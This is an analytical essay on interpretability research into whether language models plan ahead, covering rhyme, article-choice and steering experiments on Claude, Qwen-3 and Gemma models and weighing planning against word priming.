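But the example skips the step where the writer has to choose "starving" after "His hunger was like a". A strongly primed word tends to come out at the first opportunity, and "rabbit" has a priming factor of 54.6 at every point in the line. Suppose that "starving" has an ordinary probability of 0.05 after "like a" and an association of 0.5 with "rabbit", which gives a product of 0.14. If the ordinary probability of "rabbit" there were only 0.005, its product would be 0.27, and the writer would produce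 "His hunger was like a rabbit", two syllables short of Claude's version.

To explain the longer line, the skeptic has to assume that "rabbit" has an ordinary probability below about 0.0025 in the earlier position. Perhaps a model that has learned from many couplets gives rhyming words a low probability until the line is nearly full, or perhaps the strength of "rabbit" rises toward the end of the line. Either would work, but then the association with "rabbit" doesn't explain why the word comes at the end. The ordinary probability could also reflect planning, because it covers everything the model does when "rabbit" and "habit" are inactive, and that could include preparing the line in some other way.

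The Qwen-3 team tested the simplest version of the association account on "an accountant". In this version, the direction for "accountant" might point partly toward "an", so that activating the noun would directly raise the article's score. The team changed the "accountant" features again while freezing the model's other features, which left only the direct effect. The effect was much weaker. Setting the features to zero did less harm than before, and boosting them worsened the choice of article as often as it improved it. Part of the influence must therefore run through other features that promote "an".

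A skeptic can call this chain mediated priming, in which "accountant" activates a feature for saying "an", and that feature makes the word "an" more likely. I don't see how the freezing test could rule that out, since it shows only that the chain has more than one step.

The team anticipated another objection, that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case writing "an" would just be starting that word, with no planning involved. They answer that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the models also choose the verb to suit the number. The skeptic might say that "is" and "1" are associates too. But it is puzzling that the smaller models write "there are 1 dog", since ordinary text surely contains the same association for every model. Larger models seem to have learned to use the upcoming number in a way that the smaller ones have not, but we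 can't tell from the errors whether they learned a stronger association or a better procedure.

### Reading the injected lines

The lines that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote under injection give some idea of how these mechanisms look in practice. Lindsey and colleagues printed the following as examples of success:

| First line | "Rabbit" injected | "Green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
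| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
| There once was a bot named Claude, | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

The "timid hare" line best supports the skeptic. "Hare" doesn't rhyme with "fall", so the rhyme can't explain why the model wrote it instead of "rabbit". A defender of planning could say that the model's target was the concept of a rabbit-like animal, which it reached. That is possible, but a target that vague is hard to distinguish from a concept that is merely active.

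The line about books also looks like spreading association. Pages don't usually hop or bounce, and nothing in "Boxes of books, a reader's delight" suggests that they should, so the injected "rabbit" concept seems to have affected the verbs well before the model wrote the word. But "hop and bounce like a" also prepares the reader well for "rabbit". The verbs are therefore evidence of association, but they don't show that the association is unrelated to the ending.

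A writer that followed only associations, but was otherwise as fluent as Claude, could also have produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line does look far more like one composed toward its last word, because it uses "green" as a noun, so it can stop there, and it completes the sentence that the first line began. But "upon" follows naturally from a moon that casts its light, whatever comes next, and "meadow" and "verdant" are both obvious associates of "green". After "the meadow's verdant" the grammar requires a noun, and "green" is a noun that is already active.

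Three of the four "rabbit" lines contain "like a", and three of the four "green" lines put "and" before the last word. We'd expect the first pattern if "rabbit" simply raises comparison features whatever the subject. The second is harder to explain by association, because "and" goes with almost everything. But joining "green" to another adjective is an easy way to end a line on it when the subject has nothing to do with the colour, as with the bot that tried to be helpful. I count these endings as evidence for planning, but only slight evidence, because the researchers chose the lines from cases where the injection had succeeded.

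Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, with a vector for a rhyme sound instead of a word. They gave it the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Without steering, the model continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". A vector for the sound should not have favoured "light" as strongly as a feature for the word itself would, yet "bathed in" and "golden" suit "light" much better than they suit "height" or "fright".

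The model may have chosen "light" early and written the line to lead up to it. Or the sound may have primed "light", which in turn primed "golden". Or the model may have written "bathed in a golden" for other reasons, and "light" was then the obvious way to finish. A single line isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it suggests that steering a sound can bring in words related by meaning.

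Stock phrases are the easiest case to explain by association. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that in some of Qwen-3 14B's couplets, a feature that promotes "night" is active before the model writes "in the night". Steering models with features of this kind in the middle of simple children's stories sometimes made them produce the whole phrase. The paper describes the features as good candidates for local planning, meaning preparation for a short phrase rather than a whole line. It adds that the effect is sensitive to steering strength and that such features occur in only a small minority of couplets. Since "in the night" is a very common phrase, "night" could make "in the" more likely simply because the words often occur together.

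### When a learned association amounts to a plan

The most serious reply to the skeptic accepts that the mechanism is association but denies that this matters. On Hacker News, bobsomers asked why Olah described the astronomer example as planning "rather than simply a learned statistical artifact of the training data". FeepingCreature asked in reply why we think human planning is anything more. If learned associations reliably select the words that lead to the target, they may be how a trained network plans.

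When asked about this in the discussion of Anthropic's account, Olah agreed that the model learned its behaviour from patterns in its training text, but said that it still needs some mechanism to produce that behaviour. He said it could in principle memorise a separate response for every situation, but this becomes inefficient, and the memorised responses might fail if someone asked about an astronomer less directly. At some point, he argued, a circuit that anticipates the word at the end of the next line is simpler to learn than tens of thousands of separate cases.

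A reply beneath Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong, apparently from one of the researchers, adds that the ability would be useful in many kinds of text. In the programming language Python, for instance, a programmer writing a function's type annotation has to state what kind of value the function returns before writing its body. These arguments give a reason why training might produce such a circuit for couplets, but they don't show that Claude has one.

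The priming rule itself can be used to make the reply precise. Let $c$ be the text so far and $e$ the event that the line ends in "rabbit". If we somehow knew that $e$ would happen, Bayes' theorem would give the probability of the next word $w$ as

$$\log p(w \mid c, e) = \log p(w \mid c) + \log \frac{p(e \mid c, w)}{p(e \mid c)}.$$

The last term measures how much writing $w$ improves the chance of ending on "rabbit". The priming rule has the same form, with $a \cdot s(w,r)$ in place of that term. If training made the two terms equal, a writer that followed the priming rule would choose the same words as one that knew how the line would end. It would have no goal separate from its associations, but it is hard to say what such a goal could add.

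The skeptic can answer that the term from Bayes' theorem depends on the text so far, whereas $s(w,r)$ does not. Early in a line, "hop" may make "rabbit" more likely to follow. If only two syllables remain, "hop" leaves too little room for "rabbit", so the term from Bayes' theorem becomes negative. A fixed association is useful because it usually favors words that lead to the ending, but it will keep favoring those words even when they no longer do. If the model's associations adjust to context in this way, I think the skeptic should concede everything except perhaps the word "planning".

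Olah also speculated that many of the features that build parts of the sentence have quite general targets, perhaps animals in one case and nouns in another. This slightly favours fixed associations. If "like a" becomes more likely before any animal, the model may have learned a link between a category and a phrase and applied it to "rabbit". But people also write with general-purpose phrases when they know where a sentence is going, so general targets aren't decisive.

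Some critics have a more demanding idea of planning. In the discussion of Anthropic's account, a reader called astrange said that the model has nowhere to put a plan. This is mistaken, because every later position can use the activity on the line break. Another commenter, cgdl, made a stronger objection, taking planning to mean a kind of search, ideally with backtracking. Two candidate rhyme words were active on that line break, but the published experiments don't show the model working out how a line would go with each and discarding the worse one.

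A related objection comes from research on whether language models can plan explicitly. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that spends constant time on each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Maar and colleagues, who quote this, accept that the objection also applies to planning inside the model, but reply that models could still plan in a simpler, heuristic way. People also have limited planning abilities, yet they plan ahead when they speak, and preparing a rhyme shouldn't require much planning.

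Olah said he was fairly indifferent to what people call the mechanism as long as they agree on how it works, though most of the colleagues he had asked found "planning" the most natural word. If we set aside the demanding sense of "planning", the remaining disagreement is an empirical one about the word "like". Claude raised the probability of "like" when "rabbit" was active, but we don't know whether it would still have done so in a line where "like" led away from the rhyme.

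## What a plan must do that a primed word need not

Researchers need a testable definition of planning to find out whether a model would write "like" even where the word led away from the rhyme. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen proposed one in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, their study of Qwen-3, and Maar and colleagues proposed a similar one in a study of 23 open models. However, the two teams reached very different conclusions about couplets.

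### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if a single internal representation does both forward and backward planning. The representation must cause the model to produce a later word or concept, with at least one other token in between, and to write a context in which that word is grammatical and natural. An earlier version of the work, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, calls this a "stringent definition".

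This standard excludes some behaviour that other researchers have called planning. One group had trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story, and treated success as a sign of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment. On Llama-3 8B, their probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the model's activity at the last token of one prompt, at every layer, with the activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the story switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. The words before the animal also showed no preparation for it. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", for example, but those adjectives would suit many other animals.

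Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap in couplets. In the largest models of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, but replacing that activity redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

Maar and colleagues define forward planning as forming early representations that encode properties of a later goal, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the words in between. They call planning successful when the representations help cause the goal and the words in between make the goal more likely. The goal can be a property such as a rhyme sound, so a model can plan in this sense without settling on a particular word.

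Neither definition excludes priming, since the imaginary writer in the previous section satisfies both by accident while following only associations. Hanna and Ameisen do describe backward planning as working back from a goal, which would exclude that writer. But a test that checks only whether the middle of a line suits its ending does not show whether the model chose the middle for that purpose.

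### A rule for planned words

A planner chooses a word because it makes the target more likely to follow. For a target $r$, the choice of the next word $w$ then depends on

$$\mathrm{score}(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{context}) + b \cdot \log P(r \text{ comes later} \mid \text{context}, w).$$

In the second term, $P$ is the probability of reaching $r$ after writing $w$, and $b$ is the strength of the plan. With $b = 1$, this is the Bayes' theorem case from the previous section. The priming rule has the same first term, but its second term is $a \cdot s(w,r)$, where the association $s(w,r)$ does not depend on what the model has already written.

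For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", with "accountant" as the target, the two rules agree, because "an" often appears with "accountant" and is also the article most likely to lead to it. If the prompt is changed so that the natural answer is "a certified public accountant", the target is still "accountant", but "a" is more likely to lead to it. The table uses invented numbers, with $b = 1$ and a priming factor of 7.4 for "an", and keeps the ordinary probabilities the same in both cases.

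| Natural answer | Article | Ordinary probability | Product under priming | Chance of reaching "accountant" | Product under planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an accountant | an | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| an accountant | a | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| a certified public accountant | an | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| a certified public accountant | a | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.360 |

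The primed writer chooses "an" both times, while the planner switches to "a". A skeptic could say that "certified" is also primed and favours "a", so one example like this would not be enough to tell priming from planning.

The rule also shows why Hanna and Ameisen don't count the early "Austin" or the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 as planning. "Is" would probably follow "The capital of Texas" with or without "Austin", and each number in the sequence follows from the one before, so planning would not change the output in either case. To detect a plan, an experimenter needs a word that the model would probably not write without the target. "An" is a reasonable candidate, because "a" is much more common.

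The two rules also differ on when the target word should appear. A strongly primed word tends to appear early, whereas a planner would hold back a word meant for the end of a line. When Jacopin injected a rhyme word at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, the word opened the next line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme at the end. The priming rule predicts this, but the features he used directly promote a word as the next token, so the result may reflect the features more than the model.

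### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". They began each prompt with one completed example to show the format. For each article, they measured recall, the share of descriptions calling for that article for which the model chose it. Every model's recall for "a" was above 80%. The results for "an" depended heavily on model size, as did those for "is" in the task about departing dogs.

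| Parameters | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" | Features for the coming noun when "an" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | zero | very low | very few |
| 4 billion | intermediate | just below chance | many when the model succeeds, far fewer when it fails |
| 8 billion | intermediate, but higher | perfect | many when the model succeeds, far fewer when it fails |
| 14 billion | above 80% | perfect | many in both cases |

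The last column suggests why the middle-sized models are unreliable. They can use features for the noun when those features are active, but often don't activate enough of them.

Setting the noun features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", as the previous section described. When a model had failed to choose "an", the researchers multiplied the noun features by five, which made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. As a control, they made both changes to randomly selected features active at the same position. Zeroing those features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them did not help.

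The freezing test showed that most of this influence runs through intermediate features for saying "a" or "an", which is compatible with both planning and mediated priming. Another of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments is awkward for both readings. They activated the same noun features in the middle of children's stories, and the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. A fixed association between "accountant" and "an" should have made "an" more common there too. A model with a general ability to plan for nouns should also have supplied the article. The link from noun to article seems to work mainly in sentences that already call for an article. (The count leaves out nouns that followed "the" or an adjective, so it may understate how well the models prepared.)

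Hanna and Ameisen use "there is 1 dog left" to answer the objection that models treat "an accountant" as one long word, but they also have more direct evidence against it. When they forced the models to use the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun in 30 to 40% of cases. Models can therefore write "accountant" without first writing "an", which is hard to explain if they have stored the two words only as a unit.

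However, the same experiment with verbs weakens the answer from "there is 1". When forced to use the wrong verb, the smaller models still wrote the correct number nearly every time. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to suit the verb, and tended to write "1" after "is" even when the subtraction gave a different number. They could be following grammar, since only "1" is correct after "there is". They could also have learned a strong link between "is" and "1" that the smaller models lack. Hanna and Ameisen say the cause is unclear.

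They also tried Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "loaves" in "three loaves of bread". In ten sentences, they suppressed the features for the coming noun and injected those from another sentence. Larger models produced the expected measure word more often, with the rate rising from 20% to 52.2%. Freezing the other features removed only about half of the effect. The researchers suggest that some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so the noun can promote the measure word directly. That makes the Chinese results easier to explain by association than the English ones, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun's first sound rather than its meaning.

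### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues could shift the article in all 23 of their models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used pairs of nouns in which one takes "an" and the other "a", such as "eye" and "heart", and collected questions that suggest each noun without naming it. They steered as they had with rhymes, using the average difference in activity between 13 training questions for one noun and 13 for the other, at a token near the end of the question.

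Steering a question about an eye toward "heart" made the model answer "heart" more often. It also made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering in the opposite direction had the opposite effect. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than questions about that other noun did, but the balance of "a" and "an" still shifted as expected.

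They count this as backward planning because the article comes before the noun. But every training question for "eye" calls for "an", and every one for "heart" calls for "a". The difference between the averages could therefore contain a direction for the article itself, and the model could change the article without using the noun.

The researchers address this alternative in a small experiment on Gemma3 27B. They asked questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and started the answer with "Now there". The correct continuation is "are 3". When they steered the model toward the answer 1 on this question, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". On this question, steering must have changed the number other than through the verb, which suggests that it reached a representation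 of the answer.

The averages are less encouraging. Across all test questions with the answer 3, steering toward 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. There were about ten such questions, so the one about keys could account for nearly all of the changed verbs. On the questions with the answer 1, steering toward 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. If the model had chosen the verb based on its answer, the two should have changed together. Steering toward 3 seems to have affected the verb without changing the answer, and the vectors for "eye" and "heart" may have affected the articles in the same way.

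### Regenerating the last word

An article usually comes right before its noun or a short adjective, whereas a model that plans a couplet has to prepare for a rhyme several words away. Maar and colleagues tested whether models do this. In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers deleted the first line and the last word, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model finish the line again. If the model had written those words to lead to an "-ick" rhyme, it should now choose an "-ick" word unusually often, even though nothing in the prompt calls for a rhyme.

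Let $M$ be the second line without its last word. The regeneration rate for a rhyme family $F$, a set of words that rhyme with one another, is

$$R_F = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim F}\,[\,p(F \mid M)\,],$$

the average probability of finishing on a word from $F$, over lines that the model wrote after a first line ending in $F$. For the chance level, the researchers took the same lines and averaged how often they ended in each of the other rhyme families. Suppose that a model improvised, choosing its rhyme only at the last word and writing a line of fixed length. Then $M$ would have nothing to do with $F$ and the model would score at chance.

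Every model scored above chance. The researchers also steered the models toward a different rhyme as the models wrote the second line, then regenerated the last word without steering. The regenerated word fit the new rhyme about as often as it fit the original rhyme in unsteered lines. So the middle of the line contains information about the rhyme, and steering can change that information.

A topic-level association could produce at least part of this result. If the first line is about a bird and ends in "bird", a model that simply stays on topic may write "Its morning song was all we ever", which it would probably finish with "heard" even without the first line. Rhyming words in English verse often share a topic, as "night" and "light" or "boat" and "float" do. The chance level doesn't control for this, because lines written for the other families tend to have other topics.

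The test data may make the problem worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first lines, and in some families a large share ended in the same word. Maar and colleagues replaced the training lines in those families with a more even selection, but they don't describe doing the same for the test lines.

Steering makes the topic explanation harder to defend, because the first line stays the same and its topic still favours the original rhyme. The new topic would have to come from the steering vector, which is possible because the vector contains every average difference between two sets of lines, including differences in meaning. A vector toward "-ight" could carry the ideas of night and brightness as well as the sound, which would explain why Gemma2 9B wrote "bathed in a golden" on the way to "light". This explanation would be weaker for "-it", whose words have little in common except their sound.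 In Gemma3 27B the steered rates were close to the ordinary rates for each family, but they would also be close if topic were responsible for both. It is therefore more useful to compare the steered rates with chance in families like "-it".

Blocking attention provides some further evidence. When the researchers prevented Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line and the line break after it, its rhyming and regeneration scores both fell. The model could still attend to the rest of the first line, so the topic of those earlier words was not enough to produce the usual scores. But blocking a last word like "bird" removes its topic as well as its sound.

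A model could also pass the test by waiting for a chance to rhyme. Suppose it ignores the rhyme until the line is nearly long enough, then ends the line at the first place where a rhyming word fits well. The middle of the line would predict the rhyme because of where the model stopped, even though the rhyme had no influence on the earlier words. The model would also pass the regeneration test under steering. A couplet's rhythm limits how long the model can wait, but if it can vary the line's length by a word or two, waiting might still help.

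### Exchanging the middles of lines

Hanna and Ameisen asked a similar question but kept the first line in place. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the smaller models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting rhymes that match only in their vowel.

In couplets that a model had rhymed successfully, the researchers looked for features for the rhyme's sounds at the end of the first line. They multiplied these features by −3 and injected the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the researchers' definition of forward planning.

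To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and the steered one, and had the model finish each. If steering had led the model to write toward the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to end the steered line with that rhyme than the original line.

| Middle of the line | Steering during the last word | Rhyme counted as correct | Success rate |
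|---|---|---|---|
| steered | toward the new rhyme | new | about 40% in larger models |
| original | toward the new rhyme | new | about the same |
| steered | none | original | nearly 60% |
| original | none | original | nearly 100% |

The steered middle was no better than the original at leading to the new rhyme. It was worse at leading to the old one, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers had selected couplets in which the original middle led to a successful rhyme. They conclude that the models lack strong backward planning, though the results for the two largest models provide slight evidence for it.

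Steering did change the middles of the lines. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines departed from the originals earlier than lines that the same models rewrote with random sampling. The rhyme features therefore influenced words throughout the line, but they did not make it lead up to the new rhyme any better. A plan should have improved that fit, whereas priming could have improved it by accident but did not have to. Because the steering was strong, general disruption may also have caused some of the changes.

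### Steering toward a word in prose

In some couplets, the feature for "night" is active before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen call this a "say X" feature, where X is the word. They tested such features in children's stories by taking the ten words with the most "say X" features in each model and activating those features at three, five or seven times their usual strength.

The researchers then checked whether the continuation contained the word, whether the text was coherent up to the word, and whether the model had adapted the preceding words to suit it. A program checked for the word. Claude judged coherence and agreed with the researchers on 80% of a sample. The researchers judged adaptation themselves, on 100 continuations per model that passed the other two checks and differed from the unsteered text before the word appeared.

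In one story, a girl named Mia "saw a cat and started to follow it". With the feature for "night" active, she "saw a cat in the night" instead. The feature for "dream" often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models were better at producing the word and at adapting the words before it, but even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of continuations met all three criteria. At high strengths, models sometimes wrote the word where it didn't belong, or wrote nothing else.

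Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may plan by "boosting n-grams that end in those words", where an n-gram is a short run of words. The skeptic could say almost the same thing about stock phrases like "recurring dream".

A primed model should sometimes write "recurring" and continue with "nightmare" or "problem", and should do so more often than a planner, because priming makes "recurring" more likely in its own right. The experiment can't show whether the model was primed or planning, because the researchers looked for adaptation only in continuations where the target word had appeared.

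### Why the verdicts differ

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that even large Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead in couplets. Both teams tested Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so a difference in models can't fully explain their disagreement.

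The teams set different standards. Maar and colleagues count any regeneration rate above chance as evidence of backward planning, even if the middle of the line makes the rhyme only slightly more likely. The word "universal" therefore refers to how many models show the effect, not how large it is. The size is also difficult to compare across models because, as Jacopin points out, the team multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, although the vectors' lengths ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B.

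The tests also differ in how much they depend on the middle of the line. In the regeneration test, the middle is the only clue to the rhyme, so even a weak tendency toward the new rhyme can show up. Hanna and Ameisen steer the model toward the new rhyme while it chooses the last word, which could hide a weak tendency but shouldn't hide a moderate one. Suppose the original middle gives the new rhyme a 2% chance, the steered middle gives it 6%, and steering multiplies the odds by 30. The chances become 38% and 66%, an obvious difference. If the rates are equal, either steering works or fails in a given couplet whatever the middle contains, as a defender of planning would have to argue, or these lines didn't lead toward the new rhyme.

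The most interesting difference between the experiments may be what each team steered. Hanna and Ameisen changed features selected for sound, such as a vowel or a final consonant. Maar and colleagues added the whole average difference between two sets of lines, which can include meaning. If words prime their associates, a vector that partly encodes brightness should make "golden" more likely before "light", while a vowel alone has few associates to prime. Priming by meaning would then explain why the middle of the line adapted in one experiment and not in the other. Neither team tested this, and they also steered at different strengths and in different layers.

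## Where the rhyme information sits and when it is used

Both teams redirected rhymes by steering at the end of the first line. That end consists of two tokens, the last word and the line break, and steering each one tests something different. The last word supplies the sound that the second line has to match. The line break has no sound, so if it carries rhyme information, the model must have put it there.

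Suppose the first line ends in "wing" and an experimenter changes the model's activity on that word to resemble "night". If the second line then ends in "light", the experimenter has in effect rewritten the first line, and three kinds of model could produce this result. A model that plans would choose a new target. In a primed model, the new sound would activate different words. A model that uses cue retrieval would store no target and would look back at the last word of line one when it needs a rhyme. A transformer can do this easily because the activity on "wing" stays available while the model writes.

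Changing the model's activations at the line break is a better test. If the model retrieves its cue directly from the last word of the first line, this change should not affect the rhyme. If it does redirect the rhyme, the model has stored something between the cue and the end of the second line. A skeptic can still call this an association, but has to explain why the model stores it on a separate token and uses it from there.

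Changing one layer at a time also shows where in the network the information moves. Suppose attention copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break at layer 30, and the model later reads it only from the line break. A change to the last word at layer 35 comes too late to affect the copy, and a change to the line break at layer 20 comes too early, because the copy then arrives and restores the original rhyme. Across the layers, the last word should lose its influence at about the layer where the line break gains it.

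### Steering the last word and the line break

Maar and colleagues could redirect the rhyme in all 23 models by steering the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. Steering the line break had a pronounced effect only in the middle layers of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. For each model and pair of rhymes, the team reported results from whichever layer and token worked best. In most models that token must have been the last word, so most of the steering evidence for "a universal mechanism" comes from changing the word that sets the rhyme.

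Even in the two Gemma models, steering at the line break was slightly less effective. The researchers suggest that some information about the rhyme travels from the last word to the second line without passing through the line break. Their experiment with blocked attention supports this. Gemma3 27B still rhymed and did well on the regeneration test when they blocked only one of the two tokens, so it can apparently get the rhyme from either.

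The team then looked for the parts of Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line. An attention layer contains several heads, which move information between positions in parallel. They steered the line break at layer 27 and found places in the middle of the second line where this sharply changed the model's next-word probabilities. They then ran the model without steering, but at those places replaced the output of two heads, in layers 30 and 31, with their output under steering.

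To measure the effect, they compared the raw scores of two possible continuations. Let $d$ be the score of the first token that the steered model prefers, minus the score of the first token that the unsteered model prefers. The share of the steering effect that the two heads account for is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}.$$

In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the second had reached "And stood for years, enduring". The unsteered model continued "every trick". Steered toward "-ain", it continued "sun and rain". The value of $d$ was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads replaced, so replacing the heads recovered 89% of the effect. In the other three couplets it recovered 59%, 93% and 66%. In the couplet with 66% recovery, the replacement did not change the model's preferred word.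 Four couplets are a small sample, but I find it striking that replacing two heads recovered so much of the effect.

Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They noticeably affect the next word only at certain positions, usually towards the end of the line. MLP layers 30 to 39 then turn the information the heads carry into predictions of particular words.

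The "brick" example is relevant to backward planning because the heads changed a word that doesn't rhyme. "Sun" is unrelated to the sound "-ain" unless the model is already likely to write "rain", so the rhyme information influenced the wording two words before the rhyme. But "sun and rain" is a familiar pair, so "rain" could have primed "sun". The steering vector may also have encoded the idea of weather as well as the sound.

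### Qwen-3 looks back near the end of the line

The couplet circuit in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* comes close to pure cue retrieval. The researchers took couplets that Qwen-3 models had rhymed successfully, up to 100 per model, and built an attribution graph for each rhyme word. In one couplet, the 14-billion-parameter model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

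The graphs for the larger models showed a similar sequence. The model starts the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Partway through, features become active that usually appear a few tokens before the end of a line of verse. Attention then goes back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line, and brings features for the rhyme sound, such as "-ayed", into the second line. These stay active until the model writes "laid", after which end-of-line features promote the full stop and line break.

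Attribution graphs can't show why the model attended to earlier tokens, so the researchers tested this part of the circuit by steering. They classed a feature as end-of-line if most of its strongest activations came just before a line break, and as near-end if most came two to four tokens before one.

| Features | Where the researchers steered | Multiplier | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-line | from the second token of line two | 5 | the line ended early |
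| End-of-line | after the completed rhyme | −5 | the line kept going |
| End-of-line | end of line one | −5 | fewer than 20% of lines rhymed |
| Near-end | from early in line two | 5 | the rhyme came over two tokens early |
| Near-end | throughout line two | −5 | fewer than 20% of lines rhymed |

The rhyming figures apply to models larger than 0.6 billion parameters. All of these couplets rhymed without steering because the researchers had selected only couplets that did. The steered lines remained fluent, which makes it less likely that steering had simply damaged the model.

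Hanna and Ameisen also ran a narrower test that changed only where attention went. They found the five heads whose attention to the end of line one fell most when the near-end features were suppressed, and redirected that attention to the first token of the text, where unneeded attention tends to go. Rhyming fell again, but by less than when they suppressed the features themselves. These heads seem to account for much of the model's attention to the end of line one, but other parts of the model must also contribute.

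The priming account needs an explanation for why a strongly primed rhyme word doesn't appear until the end of the line, and the circuit suggests one. In Qwen-3, the rhyme sound may have little influence until the near-end features draw attention back to it. When the researchers boosted those features, models rhymed too early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". We'd expect roughly this if the priming of a rhyme word grew stronger near the end of the line.

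A skeptic can cite this result, since Qwen-3 places rhymes well without needing an early target. But the association between the sound and the word doesn't determine where the word goes. The model has also learned to detect when a line of verse is nearly over and to retrieve a rhyme then. This procedure is useful for writing verse, even if it starts too late to count as planning the line.

### Readable but unused

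Many models have information about the rhyme at the line break, whether or not they use it. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict, from a model's activity at one layer and one position, which rhyme word the model would go on to write. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the first lines, and each model they studied completed the couplets.

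As a control, the researchers trained similar probes on ordinary text. Probes trained to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. Rhyme words also came about eight tokens after the line break, on average, but the rhyme probes predicted them far more accurately. The rhyme probes did best when applied at the last word of line one and at the line break, and much worse at the opening words of line two.

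This contrast grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy between the line break and the first word after it rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. The gap could have been zero in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but it was clear in the largest model of each family.

A probe can do well at this task just by finding the rhyme sound of line one, which narrows the choice to a few common words. Ma and Rui call one version of this possibility "passive attention accumulation", in which attention copies information about the rhyme word to the line break, but the model never uses that copy to write the second line.

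They used activation patching to test whether the model uses the rhyme information, with five pairs of first lines. The lines in each pair differed in their last word, as in "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". The other pairs were doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. The words in each pair are close in meaning, so a patch changes the sound but leaves the topic much the same. This avoids a weakness of steering with average differences, which can encode the topic as well as the rhyme.

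The prompts also supplied the opening words of line two, such as "and hoped that", and the model wrote the rest. A patch succeeded if the line rhymed with the other prompt's word, for example by ending "someone would appear" after a first line that ended in "fright". The table gives the success rate for replacing the activity on one token at every layer at once.

| Model | Patch on the last word | Patch on the line break |
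|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In most of these models, patching the line break has almost no effect on the rhyme, though a probe can read the rhyme there. The models might still use the line break. The last word kept the original rhyme when the researchers patched the line break, so a model that used both tokens but relied on the last word whenever they conflicted would give the same result. Even so, a rhyme target at the line break that the last word always overrides would be a very weak plan.

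In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information appears to move from the last word to the line break. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the last word lost most of its influence at around layer 30, just as the line break gained influence. The effect at the line break reached 63% at layer 33. This figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs, with individual rates from 40% to 90% and a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. As a check, Ma and Rui steered with average differences at the line break on a larger set of lines, which redirected the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases between layers 30 and 40.

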